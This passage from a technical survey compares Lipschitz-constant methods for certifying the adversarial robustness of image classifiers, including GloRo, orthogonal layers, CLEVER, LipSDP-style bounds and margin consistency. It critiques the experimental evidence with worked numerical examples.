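Local bounds improved on GloRo in all three columns, but by only one to six percentage points of certified accuracy. Training with a global bound already makes that bound much tighter, so a local bound has less room to improve on it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the tighter global bound from Fazlyab and colleagues raised certified accuracy more than local bounds did. On Tiny-ImageNet, it did worse than both GloRo and local bounds, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe their result as on par with the state of the art.

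A local slope limit has to be computed separately for every new image. Fazlyab and colleagues add that other local techniques, which track the range of each unit's values through the network instead of its slope, may be more accurate for a similar amount of computation. A weakness of their own global approach is that the number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, has 19,900 pairs.

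### Certificates based on too small a slope

A program can issue false certificates even if the theorem behind it is correct, as Tobler and colleagues showed for GloRo's original implementation. Underestimating L is enough to cause this, because it makes the certified radius too large.

The power method, which estimates a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, produces such underestimates if it stops too early. For example, a matrix might stretch one direction by 1.1 and leave the perpendicular direction unchanged. If the method starts from a unit vector with a component of 0.1 along the stretched direction, its estimate after five rounds is only 1.007. Dividing the matrix by this estimate leaves a slope of 1.093 instead of 1. In 20 such layers, the slope could reach 5.9, so a certificate that assumes a slope of 1 could be almost six times too large.

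Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its transpose and computes the estimate from the Frobenius norm of the result, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. In the same example, three rounds give 1.114. If the estimate is slightly too high, the certificate is still valid but slightly smaller than it could be.

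Orthogonal layers avoid the estimate, but their slope is exactly 1 only in exact arithmetic. *LipNeXt* trains with 16-bit numbers, which are precise to two or three digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that its certificates therefore depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Its 32-block networks apply 64 orthogonal matrices, two per block. If each had a slope of 1.001, the network's slope could reach 1.07, and every certificate would have to shrink by about 6%. A program can correct for this by computing an upper bound on the slope of each trained matrix and dividing the certificates by the product of these bounds.

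## The methods compared by slope and radius

The training methods limit the slope in different places and over different distances, but Definition 1 can be used to describe them all. Lassance and colleagues classified the four methods they compared in 2019 by the domain R, the norm, and whether the method controls the slope α and the radius r.

| Method | Domain R | Slope α | Radius r | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
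| Parseval | all inputs | yes | no | L2 and L∞ |
| L2-nonexpansive | all inputs | yes | no | L2 |
| Laplacian | training examples | approximately | yes | L2 and cosine |
| Adversarial training with PGD | training examples and perturbed copies | no | yes | L∞ |

The entries for Parseval training and the Laplacian regulariser overstate what these methods do. Parseval training only encourages its slope limit, whereas L2-nonexpansive networks enforce theirs. The Laplacian regulariser has no radius setting and never evaluates the network at a perturbed input, so it is local only in that it compares training examples with one another.

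The next table covers other methods using the same columns. Its entries are an interpretation, since neither Lassance and colleagues nor the methods' inventors classify them this way. One of the methods is MaCS, a training loss from *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), which adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first is max(0, 1 − m)², where m is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The second penalises divergence between the outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy.

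| Method | Domain R | Slope α | Radius r | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | training examples | penalised | no (limit r → 0) | L2 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regulariser | training examples | penalised for score differences | no (limit r → 0) | L2 |
| Slope training (Casadio and colleagues) | training examples | penalised | yes | L∞ |
| Sampled neighbours (Khan and colleagues) | training examples | penalised above a threshold | roughly, by noise width | L2 |
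| Local linearity | training examples | no, limits the change in loss | yes | L∞ |
| TRADES | training examples | no, limits the change in output | yes | L∞ |
| MaCS | training examples | no, limits the change in output | only by choice of perturbation | depends on perturbation |
| GloRo | all inputs | penalised through an upper bound | no | L2 |
| Orthogonal layers | all inputs | fixed at 1 | no | L2 |
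| LiST | all inputs | fixed after calibration | no | L2 |

Slope training matches Definition 1 most closely, because it penalises the slope from each training example within a fixed radius. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks use TRADES and similar losses, which control the radius but not the slope. GloRo's slope limit holds at every distance, and the radius in its loss is the certified radius that training aims for.

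The columns leave out the score gap, which is needed along with the slope to determine a safe radius. A Parseval network and a modern network with orthogonal layers therefore look nearly the same in these columns, although only the modern one is trained for gaps large enough to certify robustness.

### The slope curves of 2019

Lassance and colleagues estimated α_lim(r) for five CIFAR-10 networks, an ordinary one and one for each method in their table. They used 100 training examples and 1,000 samples of Gaussian noise, and measured distances in L∞. Every curve rose with the radius and then levelled off:

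- The ordinary network's curve rose fastest and levelled off at the highest slope.
- The Parseval and Laplacian curves rose more slowly and levelled off lower, at larger radii.
- The PGD curve levelled off at a low slope, after a transition at a radius of about 0.3.
- The L2-nonexpansive curve was also low and almost constant. Lassance and colleagues explain this by the strict global limit, which makes the function nearly linear between training examples.

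The height at which a curve levels off depends partly on confidence. Lassance and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's high plateau to its sharp transitions and to its outputs being closest to one-hot vectors. Suppose two networks both change their prediction at a distance just below 0.3. If the first network's output for the original class falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.3, the slope is 3.3. If the second network's output falls from 0.6 to 0.4 over the same distance, the slope is 0.67, even though it is no harder to fool.

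They also infer from the later plateaus of the Parseval and Laplacian networks that the boundary is further from the examples, but a later plateau can instead mean a more gradual transition. Among the functions that rise in a straight line between training points at 0 and 1, α_lim levels off at r = 0.5 for the jump and at r = 0.75 for the rise of width 0.5, although both functions cross the boundary at 0.5.

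The radii are also much larger than those of typical attacks. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the PGD network's transition at 0.3 is almost ten times the usual attack size of 8/255. The curves therefore mainly describe how the output changes on the way from one class to another, and much less how it changes at the size of a typical attack.

### Errors on corrupted images

Lassance and colleagues compared the curves with errors on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in the same 15 ways as in the tests of Laplacian networks. They included a second ordinary network as a baseline for the PGD network.

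| Network | Error, unperturbed | Error, corrupted | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 31.6% | 100 |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 103 |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 31.3% | 92 |
| PGD | 12.8% | 18.8% | 30 |
| L2-nonexpansive | 20.9% | 28.5% | 39 |
| Ordinary, matched to PGD | 5.0% | 24.4% | 98 |

The last column shows how much corruption increases the error, as a percentage of the increase for the first ordinary network. With Parseval training, the error rises by 30.5 − 10.2 = 20.3 percentage points, compared with 19.7 for that ordinary network, so the entry is 103.

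Lassance and colleagues conclude that a network can be more robust if its function is smooth near the class boundaries. They judge this smoothness by whether the network's curve rises at distances typical of pairs from different classes and levels off at a low slope. The PGD network has such a curve and the lowest error on corrupted images, but the other results give the conclusion little support.

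One problem with relative corruption error is that it leaves out the errors a network makes on uncorrupted images. A classifier that always predicts the same class has an error of 90% with or without corruption, so its relative corruption error is 0. The L2-nonexpansive network has a lower relative corruption error than the matched ordinary network, 39 against 98, but it makes more errors on corrupted images, 28.5% against 24.4%.

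The networks also differ in more than their robustness training. Lassance and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not completely fair", since the PGD network is larger and used data augmentation, while the L2-nonexpansive network has no residual connections. Such differences matter, because even the two ordinary networks' errors on corrupted images are 7.2 percentage points apart, more than any method except PGD gained over the first ordinary network. PGD's error is 12.8 points lower than that network's, but only 5.6 points lower than that of the second ordinary network, its matched baseline.

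Parseval training flattened the curve. It slightly worsened the relative measure but slightly reduced the error on corrupted images. With five networks, a linear correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation that strong would be hard to interpret, because the two networks with the lowest curves are also the two that other groups trained with different architectures.

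Most of the corruptions don't test Definition 1 directly either, since fog or a change in contrast can move an image far outside a small ball. Gaussian noise is a closer match, and the methods ranked in the same order under it as in the slope curves. But Lassance and colleagues also used Gaussian noise to estimate the curves, so this agreement is little evidence about worst-case perturbations.

### Random noise and the steepest direction

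As in training with sampled neighbours, random noise mostly misses the steepest direction, so it underestimates the slope. Measuring distances in L∞ makes the underestimate worse. The linear score with 3,072 weights of 0.01 has an L∞ slope of 30.7.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ typically changes this score by only 0.55σ. The L∞ length of the noise is its largest entry, typically about 3.7σ among 3,072 entries, so most colour values change by much less than this. A typical sample thus gives a slope of 0.55/3.7, or about 0.15. The steepest of 1,000 samples gives a slope of about 0.5, a sixtieth of the true value.

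Sampling can rank networks in the wrong order because it underestimates some slopes by a larger factor than others. Suppose a second linear function depends on a single colour value, with a weight of 1, so its true L∞ slope is 1. Among 1,000 samples, that colour value will sometimes receive one of the largest changes, so the steepest sampled slope is about 0.9. Sampling therefore ranks the second function as steeper than the first, although the first is 30 times as steep. The order of the 2019 curves could be wrong for the same reason.

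Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested an older estimator based on slopes between random pairs of points. For a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the estimator implied an average safe L2 distance of 2.195 from the runner-up class, but the Carlini–Wagner attack reached that class at an average distance of 0.188.

### Gradient search and extreme-value estimates

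A search that follows the gradient avoids much of this error. In the linear example, one step in the direction of the gradient's sign finds the exact slope of 30.7. Yang and colleagues used ten such steps to compare training methods. In a real network the search can stop at a local maximum, so it still gives only a lower bound on α_lim.

Weng and colleagues proposed a different estimator, CLEVER, which infers the largest slope from the distribution of random samples. For each image and each rival class, it proceeds as follows:

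1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image. At each one, compute the gradient of the predicted class's lead over the rival, and keep the length of the longest gradient.
2. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead at the image by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

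Extreme-value theory justifies the third step. If the maxima of many independent samples converge to a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families, and the reverse Weibull family suits a quantity with a finite maximum. CLEVER also has an advantage over sampled slopes, because the gradient gives the steepest direction at each sampled point, so only the location is random. However, it estimates the slope over all pairs of points in the ball, which can be much larger than the slope from the centre that Definition 1 limits.

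For the convolutional network, CLEVER estimated an average safe distance of 0.123, below the 0.188 that the attack needed to change the class. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, its estimated lower bound on the distance to the class boundary averaged 0.599, more than twice the 0.262 at which the attack changed the class. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, CLEVER's L2 score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. Weng and colleagues found these differences fairly small. On two other ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack's distance for at most 4% of images.

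Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network. The rounded function is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant. CLEVER assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the assumption without fixing the problem. With a single input, if the ramps take up a hundred-millionth of each step, the chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 0.5%.

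Rounding can have the same effect, for instance when a sigmoid unit is so close to its limit that the computer stores its gradient as zero. Goodfellow adds that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. In response, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the gradient of a non-differentiable input transformation with that of a smooth approximation. This works if the user knows which part of the network hides the gradient, but it doesn't detect a hidden gradient elsewhere.

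CLEVER's estimates can be too high or too low when compared with reliable values. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared them with guaranteed bounds and found an average error of about −1%. But at one point in the training of a 3,000-unit network, CLEVER returned 127, which the guaranteed bound showed was wrong. Its estimates at all other times were below 4. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* reports that CLEVER was 37% too low in one test and 28% too high in another.

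The same paper argues that such estimates are too unreliable to support general claims about how training affects the slope. In its exact calculations on small networks, weight decay increased the Lipschitz constant compared with training without a regulariser, even though weight decay is supposed to keep a network simple.

### Certified bounds for ordinary and robustly trained networks

Exact calculation takes too much computation for large networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes convex relaxation, which replaces the exact problem with an easier one whose solution is a guaranteed upper bound on the exact value. The best-known version, LipSDP, solves one large optimisation problem for the whole network and soon becomes too slow as layers are added.

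*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this problem into a small one per layer, so the computation grows only linearly with depth. It uses the bounds for the earlier layers to calculate the range of inputs that each unit can receive within the ball. A ReLU generally has a slope between 0 and 1, but if its input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is exactly 1. Narrower slope ranges give a smaller bound for the next layer.

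The comparison uses two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units. One was trained normally and the other with the Jacobian penalty, and both classified at least 98% of test digits correctly. The table gives the certified bound on the L2 slope, averaged over 20 points, and the share of test digits on which a 40-step PGD attack succeeded.

| Radius r | Slope bound, ordinary | Slope bound, penalised | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, penalised |
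|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 1.99% | 1.88% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The penalised network has the lower bound and the lower attack success at every radius, as expected from the definition. But the two measures are informative at different radii. At r = 1/2, where the attack results differ most, each network has almost the same bound at all 20 points, so the bound gives almost no local information. At r = 1/256, the bounds vary from point to point and differ by more than a factor of two between the networks, but each network's attack success rate is close to its ordinary error. Two networks are also too few to show that the slope explains the difference in robustness.

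A smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller slope either, because the bounds can be very loose. For a random network with 60 layers, the most accurate variant of the method gave a bound of about 10¹² at r = 1/5 and 0.00003 at r = 1/25. The gradient at the centre was 0.000006, so the second bound was close to the lowest possible value. The first bound alone doesn't show how steep the network actually is within r = 1/5.

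The bounds for one digit in the penalised MNIST network show the trade-off between slope and radius. The digit's score gap is about 0.97, and its certified radius is the smaller of r and gap / (√2 × slope bound).

| Radius r | Slope bound | Gap divided by √2 times the bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.0313 | 47.5 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.0156 | 34.9 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
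| 0.0078 | 14.3 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |

Choosing the best radius for each of the 20 digits gave an average certified radius of 0.0122, about six times the radius certified using the product of the layers' slopes. But PGD still failed on more than 95% of test digits at a distance of 0.5, about 40 times the average certified radius.

The method covers fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional ones to future work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study pretrained convolutional networks in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They estimate the slope locally because they consider global numerical bounds too loose to be useful. An adversarial example lies close to an image of another class, so a slope limit keeps its score gap small. Their detector therefore rejects every input with a suspiciously small gap.

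On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every adversarial example in the test, but the estimated slope was high enough to guarantee rejection for only 62% to 82% of them. Taking the largest of several estimates raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but it also made the detectors reject more unperturbed images. At an L2 radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images on an ordinary network and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one.

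### Ranking images by score gap

Because slopes are hard to estimate, it would be convenient to judge each image by its score gap alone. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the score gap and the distance to the boundary always rank two images in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every perturbation size, some threshold on the gap separates the robust images from the others.

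The gap and the distance are related through the slope. Let s be the average rate at which the gap shrinks along the shortest path to the boundary, so that

boundary distance = score gap / s.

If s is about the same for every image, the gap ranks them correctly. A slope limit caps s but doesn't make it equal across images, so it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary.

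The tests covered 19 robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. The Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order, was between 0.68 and 0.85 for all but two networks. At 0.75, the gap puts 87.5% of pairs in the right order. For an adversarially trained network with this correlation, a threshold that flagged 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 23% of the robust ones.

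For the two exceptions, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.43, and the same kind of threshold flagged more than 80% of the robust images. One of these networks had 63.9% accuracy under attack, among the highest in the test, so a network can be robust without being margin-consistent. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge the distance to the boundary, but two networks are too few to establish a cause.

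These two networks still contained some information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the boundary distance from the activations before the last layer, using 5,000 training images whose distances they had measured with an attack. This raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. They caution that all their distances depend on such attacks, so the gap can predict vulnerability but can't certify an image as safe. They also warn that very long training may destroy margin consistency, because it pushes the activations of all images in a class towards a single point.

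The ranking is of little use for networks without robust training, in which almost every image is close to the boundary. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to images of lung cancer tissue, makes the same point.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how far the scores move when an image is perturbed, without searching for the boundary, in 84 training runs of convolutional networks and transformers. In the convolutional networks, the size of the movement was almost unrelated to the gap (correlation −0.02), so the images that changed class were mostly those with small gaps. Among images with similar gaps, the movement was hardly better than chance at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones.
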